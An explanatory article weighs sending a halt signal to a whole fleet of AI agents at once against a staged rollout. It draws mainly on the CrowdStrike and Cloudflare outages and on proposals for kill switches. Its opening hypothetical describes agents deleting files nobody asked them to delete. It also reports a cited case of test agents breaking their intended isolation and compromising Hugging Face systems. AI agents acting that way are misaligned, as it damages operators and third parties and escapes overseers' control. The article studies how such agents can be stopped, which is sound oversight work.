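# Emergency speed versus staged rollout for global halt signals

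## What is a global halt signal, and what is a staged rollout?

A halt signal is an instruction to stop or pause running software. It is global when an operator addresses it to its whole fleet, meaning every machine or AI agent the operator can reach with a change. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by itself, such as running commands, editing files and using outside services. A staged rollout is the usual careful way to change a fleet. The operator changes a small part first, checks its health, and only then extends the change further. The two conflict because a halt signal limits harm by arriving everywhere at once, while a staged rollout works by making most of the fleet wait.

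Suppose a company runs 5,000 agents, and its monitoring shows dozens of them deleting files that nobody asked them to delete. The company doesn't know how many others are doing the same. It can send a halt signal to all 5,000 now, or it can send the signal to 50, watch for ten minutes to see whether they stop cleanly, and then send it to the rest. Waiting leaves 4,950 agents running for ten more minutes. The risk of halting all of them now is that the signal itself may be bad. It might cut agents off halfway through writing to a database, or crash machines that the agents share with other programs. A halt signal that does damage beyond the intended stop is a faulty halt, and sending one to all 5,000 agents at once leaves no part of the fleet untouched.

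Those numbers are invented, but the scale is realistic. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how about 1,200 OpenAI agents under test in July 2026 found a way to communicate, although their designers had meant to isolate them, and how 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A month earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The stop affected far more people than the order covered, even though nothing malfunctioned.

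The kill switch is the mechanism that receives a halt signal and switches off a feature, a program or an agent. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for such mechanisms, uses the term more narrowly, for something that halts an AI's task while it runs and before any harmful action completes. Under that definition, halting an AI after it has deleted the files would not count.

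Perez objects to the whole phrase because he thinks it makes stopping sound like an engineering problem, when much of the difficulty lies in who may stop what, on what evidence, and who answers for a stop that fails or that nobody should have ordered. Even with the red stop button beside an escalator, people may not press it when they should. In February 2026, at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, riders spent more than twenty minutes passing a man caught in the steps without pressing it. Anyone can also press it for no reason, and the sudden stop can injure the people on board. The question of delivery is narrower than Perez's, and concerns how fast the signal should travel once somebody with the authority has decided to stop a fleet.

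### One ordinary change, step by step

Cloudflare runs data centers in hundreds of cities that carry and filter traffic for other companies' websites. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how the company releases a new version of a program on that network. The team that owns the program must first define which measurements will show success or failure, how the rollout will proceed, and what to do if it goes wrong. The new version then handles the traffic of Cloudflare's own employees. If the measurements stay healthy, it moves on to a small percentage of customers, starting with those on the free plan, and then to larger percentages until it serves everyone. If monitoring finds an anomaly at any stage, the system can automatically restore the old version.

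A canary is the first small part of a fleet to receive a change. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's workbook on running reliable services, gives an example in which a faulty new version fails 20% of the requests it handles. If the whole service receives that version, 20% of all requests fail. If only a canary handling 5% of the traffic receives it, the overall failure rate is 20% of 5%, or 1%. The calculation assumes that load is even and that engineers need about the same time to find and reverse the fault either way. The canary reduces the blast radius, which is the share of a fleet that a faulty change can damage before someone or something stops it.

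A canary helps only if it runs long enough, and on varied enough work, for a fault to show. The time a change spends at each stage before moving to the next is called its soak time, or "bake time" at some companies. Google warns that a handful of requests may be too few to judge a service with many functions, and that a canary run at a quiet hour will probably miss a fault that appears only under heavy load. Google Cloud compares each canary with a control group that still runs the old version, and its rollouts typically take one week. A stage already under way may finish at night or over a weekend, but no new stage starts until the responsible team is back at work.

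A week-long rollout is sensible for a new feature but too slow for stopping agents that are deleting files. Any staged halt would have to fit the canary and its soak time into minutes or less.

In guidance written with the FBI and Australia's cyber security center, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) recommends the same sequence of internal use, canary and gradual expansion. It adds that teams may need an automatic breaker or an emergency stop button to break off a rollout. That button stops the delivery of a change, but software already on the fleet keeps running.

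### Code and configuration

Many companies that roll out program code in stages have released configuration changes without staging them. Code is a program's instructions, and changing it normally means installing a new version. Configuration is data that the program reads as it runs, such as a list of blocked addresses or a setting that turns a feature on. Changing it alters what the program does without a new installation. Threat data, the descriptions of suspicious behavior that security products look for, also counts as configuration.

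CrowdStrike, whose Falcon security sensor runs on customers' computers, made this distinction between software and threat data. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions of the sensor to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to customers in general, who could keep chosen parts of their fleets one or two versions behind. The sensor's code defined the types of behavior it could recognize, and separate files of threat data, called "Rapid Response Content", gave the particular values to look for. An automatic validator checked these files before release, but they did not go through a canary. The company promised a canary only after one of these files crashed Windows computers in July 2024.

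Cloudflare had made the same division. Its software went through the stages described above, while a component called Quicksilver carried configuration changes to 90% of its servers within seconds, whether an engineer or a customer made them. Quicksilver was a fast channel, which is a delivery system that sends a change to the whole fleet within seconds or minutes, without stages. It was at least ten thousand times faster than a one-week rollout.

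A new data file can crash a program just as a mistake in its code can, because the program has to interpret the file and may be unable to handle what it contains. Data changes seemed safer than code changes because they leave the tested program as it was. Google attributes a majority of its incidents to pushes of program files or configuration. CISA wants both released in phases. Cloudflare adopted this approach after its outages of November and December 2025, and by spring 2026 it was releasing most of its internal configuration changes gradually.

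Operators will often send a halt signal as a configuration change. A common kill switch is a flag that the running program checks, and Cloudflare's December 2025 outage involved a control flag in its global configuration system.

### Why security companies built fast channels

These channels were built for speed, and for some threats the case for speed is strong. On December 3, 2025, the developers of React, a popular framework for building websites, disclosed a flaw that let an attacker run code on a server by sending it a single request. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports scanning and attempted exploitation within hours. By the afternoon of December 11, Cloudflare's rules against the flaw had registered 582 million hits. Not all of these were attacks, since some of the scanning tools identified themselves with the names of security teams. Still,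 a rollout at Google Cloud's usual pace, begun on the day of disclosure, would have reached its last customers around December 10, after most of that traffic had arrived.

Staging a protective change carries a further risk that staging a new feature does not. CISA notes that attackers reverse-engineer patches to find the flaws they repair, then attack systems that have not yet installed them. Releasing a patch to 5% of customers therefore protects those customers but may also show attackers how to target the other 95%.

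In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) examined 495 flaws that the security firm added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. For about 116 of them (23.43%), the evidence of exploitation dated from the day the flaw entered the public catalogue or earlier. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report on intrusions, estimated the mean time to exploitation at minus seven days, so attackers were often at work before a patch existed. In such cases, a quick detection rule may be the only defense available. However, the median time to exploitation in Garrity's data was 80 days, and the list leaves out most published flaws, which nobody is known to have exploited.

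The argument for a fast channel holds for only a minority of protective updates, but the companies sent the rest through it too because it already existed. Cloudflare now says near-instant global change is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". CISA tells firms to consider the speed of urgent security fixes separately from that of routine content. Neither position settles how fast to send halts, which are rare and nearly always urgent.

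### Protective updates, feature kill switches and agent stops

The public record on fast channels covers pushes with quite different purposes. A protective update gives a fleet new defenses and should leave everything running. The CrowdStrike outage and the Cloudflare outages of July 2019 and November 2025 each began with one. A feature kill switch turns off one component so that the rest can keep running. Cloudflare was using one when its network failed in December 2025. An agent stop halts whole agents.

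Agent stops vary in scope. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026 and not a law, would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts, or shut the system down. It would also have the regulator consider milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability, and moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version, as well as the risk that a measure disrupts critical infrastructure. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) discusses the more extreme step of shutting down an entire datacenter that is running a rogue AI. Perez adds that an agent's work may be spread over models, tools and cloud services under different owners, so that a stop at one point leaves activity running at another. A feature kill switch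 rarely faces this difficulty.

Protective updates are evidence about the delivery channel, but only indirect evidence about halts. They show what happens when a bad file reaches every machine within seconds, and how long people take to notice and reverse it. A halt sent through the same channel to the same kind of program would carry the same risks. But nobody sent those updates to stop anything, so it would be a mistake to infer a failure rate for halts from them. A halt can be as simple as one flag, so it can presumably be malformed in fewer ways than a file of detection rules, which is complicated and changes often. However, operators rarely use halts, and a fault in a rarely used path can stay hidden for a long time.

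The health checks differ as well. If machines stop reporting after a protective update, something has gone wrong, but operators want agents to stop reporting after a halt. An alarm that detects only silence can't distinguish a clean stop from a crash. The feature kill switch is more relevant evidence because it is meant to turn something off, though disabling one component of a web server is still very different from stopping an agent in the middle of a task.

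### Fail open, fail closed, fail stale

The damage from a bad push depends largely on what the receiving program does when it cannot read what it received. Cloudflare adopted rules for this after its outages. They cover its bot management system, which judges whether a website visitor is a person or an automated program. If a new data file is unreadable, the system keeps using the last good one, which is called failing stale. If that file is missing too, the system lets visitors through without the usual check, which is called failing open.

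A system that fails closed stops working when something it depends on fails. Customers logging in to Cloudflare's control panel must first pass a test that screens out bots. In the November 2025 outage the test was unavailable, so customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings. Cloudflare now prefers to fail stale where possible, and otherwise chooses between failing open and failing closed based on whether reduced service is better than none.

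That order suits a web service, which is meant to keep running, but it works badly for a halt. An agent that receives a garbled halt signal and fails stale will follow its last good instruction, which was to run, so failing stale has the same effect here as failing open. An agent that fails closed will stop, as the operator intended. But it will also stop whenever the channel breaks, and if the whole fleet depends on that channel, a fault can cause a global halt that nobody ordered.

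## How did one CrowdStrike update crash millions of Windows computers at once?

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a small file of threat data through its fast channel. The file accidentally caused the company's Falcon sensor to crash millions of the Windows computers it protected. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines stayed down for days because they crashed before they could download the corrected version.

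### Two routes to the same machine

Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind on the sensor's code, but that choice did not apply to Rapid Response Content. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, testified under oath in September 2024 that the company released ten to twelve content updates a day and that each went "to all customers in one session" (House Committee on Homeland Security, hearing record, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025). Customers could not choose when to receive them.

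The faulty file affected sensor version 7.11 and later, so delaying sensor updates would have helped only customers whose sensors were older than 7.11, a version released almost five months earlier. Meyers said CrowdStrike had not treated content as code because it was "strictly configuration information". The company now releases content in stages.

The July 19 update was routine. According to CrowdStrike, its purpose was to gather telemetry (reports from the sensors about activity on their machines) on possible new attack techniques. In his spoken statement, Meyers called it an update about "a new threat", which sounds more urgent, but in his written statement he attributed it to regular operations. In its two reviews, the company named no attack that the file was needed to stop. A delay of a few hours would probably have done customers very little harm.

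### Twenty inputs for twenty-one fields

Windows programs can pass data to one another through named pipes, which attackers can abuse. Version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a template for detecting such abuse. The template defined the fields that a detection rule could examine, and CrowdStrike sent out the rules in a data file, Channel File 291. On each computer, a part of the sensor called the Content Interpreter compared the rules with the machine's activity.

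CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the template's definition file, which listed 21 fields, and the sensor's code, which supplied the interpreter with only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm at first because every early rule had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard accepts any value, so the interpreter never had to read the missing one.

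On July 19 CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which gave a specific value to match in field 21. A machine crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of activity on a named pipe, not when the rules arrived. The sensor assembled its 20 values as a list of 20 memory addresses, and the interpreter, following the new rule, looked for a 21st. It read whatever lay next in memory and treated it as an address. That address passed the code's check for empty addresses but didn't point to valid memory, so trying to read from it crashed the computer.

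Programmers call this an out-of-bounds read. A simple check that the list had a 21st entry would have prevented it, and CrowdStrike added one on July 25. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) confirms the diagnosis, based on the company's own analysis of the crash reports.

The same mistake in an ordinary program would have crashed only that program. But the interpreter ran inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and which every other program depends on. As Microsoft explains, code in the kernel can't fail and restart like a normal application. CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to cope with problematic content, but the usual error handling can't catch this kind of error in the kernel.

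Security companies work in the kernel because a driver there can watch the whole system and start before most malware does, and because an attacker with administrator rights will find it harder to disable. Meyers argued that these advantages make kernel access necessary on Windows, though he agreed that a crash outside the kernel would affect only the application. Microsoft advises keeping a small sensor in the kernel to collect data and enforce decisions, and reading content files outside it, where a program can recover. That seems right for this case, since the part that failed was reading a data file.

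Keeping the previous file whenever a new one is unreadable would not have prevented the crash by itself, because the sensor could read this file. The fault appeared only when the interpreter applied the new rule to live activity, and by then the whole machine was crashing.

### Why the validator and the stress test passed it

CrowdStrike tested its content, but every test before July 19 missed the problem with field 21. The validator compared the new rules with the template's definition, which listed 21 fields, so a rule that used all 21 looked correct. The validator did not check how many values the sensor would actually supply, which was one fewer. Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the sensor was like a chess player asked to move a piece to a square that doesn't exist.

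The developers' automated tests had the opposite problem. They ran the template on real sensors, which supplied 20 values, but all 12 fixed test cases used rules with a wildcard in field 21. The stress test of March 5, 2024, covered a variety of operating systems and workloads, and used a rule designed to match any possible value. Such a rule is sensible for checking whether a template overloads a machine, but it meant that the interpreter never tried to read the 21st value, so more load would not have exposed the fault.

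CrowdStrike released the first rule of this type on the same day, and three more between April 8 and April 24. All four ran without trouble. CrowdStrike says it released the July rules based on the March test, its trust in the validator and the success of those earlier releases. But the four successes were evidence only about rules with a wildcard in field 21. The company had stress-tested the template with one rule and did not require a similar test for each later rule, so customers' machines were the first to run the new combination.

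The validator's long record probably made this seem reasonable. Meyers said it had been in place for more than a decade, and that he knew of no earlier failure of this kind. At ten to twelve updates a day, ten years comes to roughly 40,000 updates. But the number of past successes is a poor measure of risk when every update goes to the whole fleet, because one failure can outweigh all of them.

Representative Eric Swalwell reminded the hearing that a faulty update from another security company, Symantec, had also crashed Windows computers in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing updates incrementally, moving code out of the kernel, and building a way to return a machine automatically to a working state. Seventeen years later, CrowdStrike's content channel had no staged release, and its sensor still read content in the kernel.

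### How many machines, and at what cost

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and reverted it at 05:27. It could affect any Windows machine that ran sensor version 7.11 or later and was online between those times, but not Macs or Linux machines.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated, the day after the outage, that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Crash reports would give a lower figure because Microsoft collects only a sample, from customers who agree to share them.

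The 1% figure makes the update's reach look smaller than it was. The file went to every eligible Windows computer that was online and running CrowdStrike's sensor, and many of those machines belonged to organizations that run critical services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals canceled operations, and some emergency call centers stopped working.

The best-known estimate of the losses comes from *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) by Parametrix, which sells insurance against technology outages. Parametrix left out Microsoft and found disruption at 124 of the other 499 Fortune 500 companies, including every airline. It put their direct losses at $5.4 billion, an average of $43.6 million per affected company (Axios, *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). Healthcare companies lost the most in total, followed by banks and airlines. Parametrix expected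 insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the total, and two other firms in the insurance industry also expected most of the damage to be uninsured (Gorelick, 2024).

The $5.4 billion estimate comes from a financial model, not companies' accounts, so it could be much too high or too low for the firms it covers. It almost certainly understates the cost of the whole outage, because it leaves out smaller companies, public bodies, most of the world outside the United States, and losses at businesses that depended on the affected firms.

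If one failure in 40,000 unstaged updates cost $5.4 billion, which is only a partial figure, the average loss is about $135,000 per update. This estimate is crude because it relies on a single accident and assumes the same pace of updates for ten years. Still, few routine telemetry updates can have been worth an extra $135,000 because they reached every computer at once.

### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the machines

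CrowdStrike quickly found and reverted the fault. Three minutes later, it published its first public alert, *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024). Computers that were still running needed no repair, and those that came online later received the good file.

A machine that had crashed still had the faulty file on its disk, and the sensor's driver loads early in startup. After a restart, the machine had to connect to the internet and download the corrected file before the next named-pipe notification crashed it again. Some machines did this in time, while others kept crashing and restarting. CrowdStrike therefore told customers to restart, preferably on a wired network, which connects considerably faster than Wi-Fi.

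A machine might need several restarts before it got through. Stanford University IT's *CrowdStrike Outage Affecting Windows Computers Worldwide* warned that it could take as many as 15 to 20. Microsoft gave similar advice for virtual machines on its Azure cloud, according to 404 Media's *To Fix CrowdStrike Blue Screen of Death Simply Reboot 15 Straight Times*.

If restarting failed, somebody had to start the computer in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows, then find the file and delete it. If the disk was encrypted with BitLocker, Windows' built-in encryption, this could also require that machine's recovery key. An administrator could repair a cloud server remotely by detaching its disk, connecting it to a healthy server, deleting the file and moving the disk back. Someone usually had to repair a laptop or an airport check-in terminal in person. Parametrix found that industries relying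 heavily on physical computers took longer to recover than those running in the cloud. At the hearing, Representative Mike Ezell of Mississippi said that workers in rural areas could have waited days for the right technician.

Repairs sped up as CrowdStrike reduced the manual work involved. It first offered a USB drive that deleted the faulty file when a computer started from it, and on July 22 it introduced an automated method. Meyers said most of the recovery came after that. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes a further step on July 23, when the company added the file to the list of known-bad files in its cloud. Some looping machines could then recover by themselves if they had a strong network connection. Meanwhile, Microsoft had more than 5,000 support engineers working around the clock (Microsoft, 2024).

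CrowdStrike reversed the faulty update in 78 minutes, but the fleet as a whole took about ten days to get close to normal. By July 24, the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of what it had been the week before the update, and by July 29 it was about 99%. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

The gap arose because a computer had to start, connect to the network and keep the sensor running to receive the correction, and the faulty file had broken that process. A faulty push can disable the channel needed to correct it, however fast that channel is. An operator who plans to undo a bad halt with a second signal faces the same problem. If the halt crashes the machines that run the agents, or cuts them off from the network, the order to resume will not reach them.

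One remedy is a second channel that doesn't depend on the broken system. Microsoft announced one for Windows later in 2024, and SecurityWeek's *After CrowdStrike Outage, Microsoft Debuts ‘Quick Machine Recovery’ Tool* calls it a direct response to the outage. According to Microsoft's *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows*, a computer that fails to start several times enters a separate recovery environment, connects to the internet from there, and checks Microsoft's servers for a repair. If one exists, the computer applies it without loading the faulty driver, then restarts.

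This would have spared technicians many visits in July 2024, but not all. The computer still needs a network it can join from the recovery environment, and Microsoft has to have a fix ready. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent advisory firm, also expects that administrators will have to deal with some PCs one at a time because of BitLocker keys.

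## Why did two Cloudflare protective updates reach every server at once?

Cloudflare sent both updates through the channel it had built to reach its whole network within seconds. One was a rule that brought down the network on July 2, 2019, and the other was a data file that did the same on November 18, 2025. Both were routine, and neither was a response to an attack in progress.

### A channel that skipped the test sites

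In 2019 Cloudflare already released its software in stages. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019), written by the company's chief technology officer, describes the test sites. DOG served employees, PIG (short for guinea pig) served some free customers, and three canary sites in different parts of the world served both paying and free customers. The whole process took hours or days.

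Firewall rules did not have to go through this process. Cloudflare's web application firewall inspects requests on their way to a customer's website and blocks those that look like attacks. In May 2019 Cloudflare quickly released a rule against a serious flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and soon saw a large spike in attempts to exploit it. To allow such quick responses, the company's written procedure let engineers send a rule change to the whole network at once.

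The rules traveled through Quicksilver. Plouviez explains in *Introducing Quicksilver* that each data center has to keep working even if it loses contact with the rest of the company, so every server holds its own copy of the configuration. Servers fetch changes from main nodes, which fetch them from a few top-level nodes. In 2019 Quicksilver handled about 350 changes per second, and 99% of them reached every machine worldwide within 2.29 seconds. The network then covered more than 180 cities. It covered 330 by July 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Quicksilver v2* (2025).

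Quicksilver numbers its changes so that a server can tell when it has missed one, uses checksums to detect damaged data, and gives each database an identifier so that changes meant for one can't end up in another. These safeguards ensure that a change arrives complete, in order and in the right place, but they don't check whether a rule is harmful.

### A rule that blocked nothing

The July 2 rule was meant to improve detection of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in its visitors' browsers. An engineer merged the change at 13:31 UTC, after colleagues approved it. An automated system built and tested it at 13:37 and began sending it out at 13:42. The first alarm went off three minutes later.

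Cloudflare had released the rule in simulate mode, which records what a rule would have blocked in real traffic without blocking it. The company used this mode to measure how often a new rule would turn away legitimate visitors. But servers still had to run the rule on live requests, and running this one used up their processing capacity.

The rule contained a regular expression, a compact way of describing a pattern in text. The part that caused the trouble can be reduced to `.*.*=.*`. A dot stands for any character and an asterisk for any number of repetitions, so the pattern means any text, then any text again, then an equals sign, then any text. The first two parts can divide the text before the equals sign in many ways, and the matching program tried them one after another.

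Graham-Cumming's example matches this pattern against `x=x`. The first part takes all three characters, which leaves no equals sign to find. The program then backtracks, meaning it gives up the last character and tries again. The second part now takes that character, so the search for an equals sign fails again. This continues until the first part holds only the first x, the second part holds nothing, and the equals sign matches. Matching these three characters takes 23 steps.

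With two x's after the equals sign, the match takes 33 steps, with three it takes 45, and with twenty it takes 555. These counts fit the formula n² + 7n + 15, where n is the number of those x's. Doubling the length of a long text therefore roughly quadruples the work, and 1,000 x's would take about a million steps. Text that doesn't match can take even more steps. Twenty x's with no equals sign took 4,067, because the program had to try every possible way of dividing the text before giving up.

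Cloudflare's servers were now doing this work on web traffic worldwide, and the processors that handled web requests rose to nearly 100% use. The firewall shared those processors with Cloudflare's other services, so the core proxy, which passes requests between visitors and websites, also failed. Visitors saw error pages, and customers could not reach Cloudflare's control panel, which ran through the same network. Graham-Cumming was told that Cloudflare had lost 80% of its traffic, and in a notice published that day, the company reported a drop of 82% at its worst (Cloudflare, 2019). The outage lasted 27 minutes, until engineers switched off the firewall rules worldwide.

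The global release was harder to justify because the rule was in simulate mode, so it blocked nothing. Customers would have lost no protection if Cloudflare had first run it for a day at the test sites. The same reasoning applies to a practice halt, in which agents record the signal but keep working. If handling the signal can crash an agent, sending a practice halt to every agent at once can crash the whole fleet, and there is no emergency to justify the speed.

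### Why nobody caught the rule

The bad expression is only one of eleven causes Graham-Cumming lists. The automated tests sent many requests through the firewall to check that it blocked attacks and let normal traffic through, but they did not measure processor use. The test suite did not take noticeably longer with the bad rule in it, so an engineer watching the tests would have had no warning. Running the rule on real traffic at a single test site would almost certainly have revealed the problem, since alarms went off within three minutes of the global release.

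Some weeks earlier, while trying to reduce the firewall's use of processor time, an engineer had mistakenly removed its protection against expressions that used too much.

Another cause on the list is that the procedure let a non-emergency rule go out globally without a staged rollout. Graham-Cumming's fuller account shows that the global release was deliberate. The engineers had an approved change request and followed the procedure it linked to, which allowed the release. The day after the outage, he had told a reporter that Cloudflare had a sequence of steps for releasing changes and that "in this case, it didn't happen", so The Register's *Cloudflare gave everyone a 30-minute break from a chunk of the internet* (2019) described the release as accidental.

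Cloudflare wrote its emergency exception to staged rollout so broadly that it covered everything the firewall team did. In the 60 days before the outage, Cloudflare handled 476 change requests for firewall rules, or about eight a day, and probably only some of them were urgent. Because no one had skipped a step by accident, better training alone might not have fixed the problem.

Reversing a rule also took much longer than releasing one, because the rollback plan required engineers to run the complete firewall build twice. Graham-Cumming lists this as a separate cause of the outage. Cloudflare promised to stage ordinary rule changes and release rules globally at once only during active attacks, and he wrote that the changes it was making meant such an outage "will never recur". But Cloudflare still sent other configuration, including data its own systems generated automatically, to the whole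 network in seconds.

### A file with too many features

The outage of November 2025 began with an automatic file of this kind. Cloudflare's bot management system uses a machine-learning model to score each request by how likely it is to come from a program. The file lists the traits, called features, that the model considers. Prince (2025), the company's chief executive, explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to its entire network because the operators of hostile bots change their tactics quickly.

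To build the file, a program queried a database for the names of the columns in a table. The query specified the table's name but not which database it was in, and two databases in Cloudflare's system contained a table of that name. Users made their queries through one, called "default", while the other, called "r0", held the underlying data. Leaving out the database name did no harm as long as the program could see only the columns in "default".

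At 11:05 UTC Cloudflare began giving accounts explicit access to "r0" as well, as part of a project to run each query under the account of the user who made it. The project was meant to make one user's bad query less likely to affect other users. From then on, the program's query returned columns from both databases, and the list of features more than doubled.

The proxy set aside memory for no more than 200 features. It normally used about 60, so the limit must have looked generous, but the new file exceeded it. (Two copies of 60 features would make only 120, and Prince does not explain where the rest came from.)

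Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the outage as a case of saturation. Every complex system has limits, and its operators may discover some of them only by exceeding them. The essay also argues that once a system is fairly reliable, the parts meant to protect it become a common source of trouble. They do more good than harm, but the complexity they add creates new ways to fail. Cloudflare's firewall and bot management system both fit this description, as would a kill switch.

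### How the old and new proxies failed

Cloudflare was replacing its core proxy at the time, and the old and new versions handled the file differently. The new one, FL2, was written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common errors. In *Cloudflare just got faster and more secure, powered by Rust*, Boulton, Goldsmith and colleagues describe how the company introduced FL2 during 2025, starting with free customers. The company rolled out every change to FL2 in many stages, with automatic tests at each one. By September most customers were using FL2, and the company reported that the main cause of new crashes so far had been faulty hardware.

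When FL2 read the oversized file, its code correctly detected that there were too many features. But the programmer had used a Rust command called `unwrap`, which treats an error as impossible and halts that part of the program if one occurs. Visitors whose requests depended on the bot management system received error pages.

The old proxy, FL, kept running and returned no errors, but it wrongly gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots ended up blocking many real people, while those who did not use the scores noticed nothing.

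FL2 failed closed because it did not pass traffic that it could not score. The old proxy kept running with wrong scores, so the result depended on each customer's own rules. The effect was close to failing closed for sites that blocked bots and close to failing open for other sites.

Crashes are more disruptive than wrong scores, but they are also much easier to detect. A health check that counted error pages would have caught FL2's failure almost immediately, but would have passed the old proxy as healthy. If Cloudflare had first tried the file on a canary of only old proxies and checked only for errors, it might well have approved the file for everyone. A useful canary has to include every version of the program that will receive the change. FL2's crash doesn't show that the old proxy was safer, because in December 2025 a different change made the old proxy return errors while FL2 handled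 it without trouble (Cloudflare, 2025).

According to Cloudflare's later review, the new proxy could have spared most customers by falling back on validated default values or by failing open.

### Three hours of failure

In his post, Prince writes that the network began to fail at 11:20 UTC, but his timeline dates the first errors on customer traffic to 11:28. The later time fits the other evidence better. An automated test at Cloudflare detected the problem at 11:31, and ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), which relies on measurements from outside the network, dates the first failures to about 11:30.

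Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after Cloudflare had replaced the bad file everywhere, so the main outage lasted just over three hours, whichever start time is used. In its review the following month, Cloudflare gave a shorter figure of about two hours and ten minutes but did not explain the difference. Full recovery took until 17:06 because engineers had to restart services that the outage had left in a bad state. A backlog of login attempts also overloaded the control panel between 14:40 and 15:30.

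Cloudflare estimates that about 20% of websites use its services (Krebs on Security, 2025). Semafor's *Cloudflare outage takes down large parts of the internet* (2025) reported that the outage affected the social network X and the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, among other services. But many customers did not lose service, and ThousandEyes found that the failures were concentrated among sites that used bot management.

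The damage also spread to products unrelated to bot detection. Workers KV, a data store that many other Cloudflare services rely on, began to fail because it sent its requests through the core proxy. Access, which checks the identity of people logging in to their companies' internal systems, failed for most users who were not already logged in. Cloudflare's debugging tools made matters worse by using large amounts of processor time to automatically collect extra information about each error.

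Some customers bypassed Cloudflare by directing visitors straight to their own servers. ThousandEyes saw the first of these switches at about 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the problem. X switched at around 13:40 and became reachable again, though the delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. Customers who switched also lost Cloudflare's bot protection, which the faulty file was supposed to keep up to date.

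### Why the outage looked like an attack

Cloudflare had introduced the new database permissions to one part of the database cluster at a time. Every five minutes, a program queried the cluster to build the feature file, and the file was bad whenever the query ran on a part that already had the new permissions. Cloudflare sent each file, good or bad, to its whole network.

Suppose the new permissions had reached a tenth of the cluster, and each query went to a random part of it. In an ordinary canary test, a tenth of the web servers would keep failing while the rest kept working, and engineers could compare the two groups. Here, every server would receive the same file, which would be bad one time in ten. The whole network would fail for five minutes about once every fifty minutes on average, then recover. The average damage would be the same as in the canary test, but healthy servers would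 never run alongside failing ones. The useful comparison was between parts of the database, but people investigating failed web requests had little reason to look there.

The database showed no sign of a problem because its answers were accurate, so even a careful health check would probably have passed the permissions change. The fault appeared two steps later, in a proxy with no direct connection to the database.

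Prince writes that it was very unusual for an internal error to let the network recover and then fail again, which led the team to suspect an attack. Other circumstances also suggested an attack. Aisuru, a botnet of hijacked devices, had recently flooded targets with huge amounts of traffic. Cloudflare's public status page, which ran entirely outside its own network, went down at the same time by coincidence, and some of the engineers thought somebody might be attacking both. Surfing Complexity considers the mistake reasonable, and notes that an intermittent fault is generally much harder to diagnose than a steady one. The cause became clearer only when the permissions had reached the entire cluster, after which every new file was bad and the network stayed down.

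The wrong diagnosis made the outage worse for London users of WARP, Cloudflare's service for securing people's internet connections. In a Hacker News discussion started by the user gucci-on-fleek (2025), Prince said his team had believed that attack traffic was entering through WARP in London, so the company temporarily disabled WARP there. He said errors had actually appeared in London first because of how the bad file spread and because it was the middle of the working day.

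ThousandEyes says the fluctuation occurred because some proxies had loaded a good file while others had crashed on a bad one, so whether a request succeeded depended on which proxy it reached. Prince says instead that the entire system recovered and failed together. His explanation of the main pattern is more convincing, because he had access to the internal data and because ThousandEyes saw the same test of the same service succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed at 11:45. Still, his remark about London suggests that the file did not affect every place at exactly the same moment.

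### When only one layer goes through stages

Cloudflare tested its software in stages in both 2019 and 2025, and in 2025 it was also staging the database change that caused the outage. These precautions didn't limit the damage, because in each outage something that had not gone through stages came between the staged rollout and the customer.

A staged rollout of code tests the code only with the data that exists at the time. FL2 had served a growing share of Cloudflare's customers for most of a year, but every file held about 60 features, so no stage could show what would happen above 200. CrowdStrike's sensor had a similar hidden fault, which no released rule triggered until July 2024.

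Google had the same problem in June 2025. Google explains in its incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), that it had released a new version of Service Control, its system for checking customers' quotas, one region at a time. The faulty code never ran during that rollout because only a certain kind of policy change would activate it. On June 12 somebody made such a change with some fields accidentally left blank. Google's systems copied the change around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

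Staging can also fail when a system is changed gradually but feeds into another that publishes its output globally, as Cloudflare's database did. The operator believes it has limited any damage to a small part of the database, but a single query to that part can affect every server. To prevent this, Cloudflare would have had to stage the feature file as well, or at least test each new file before sending it out.

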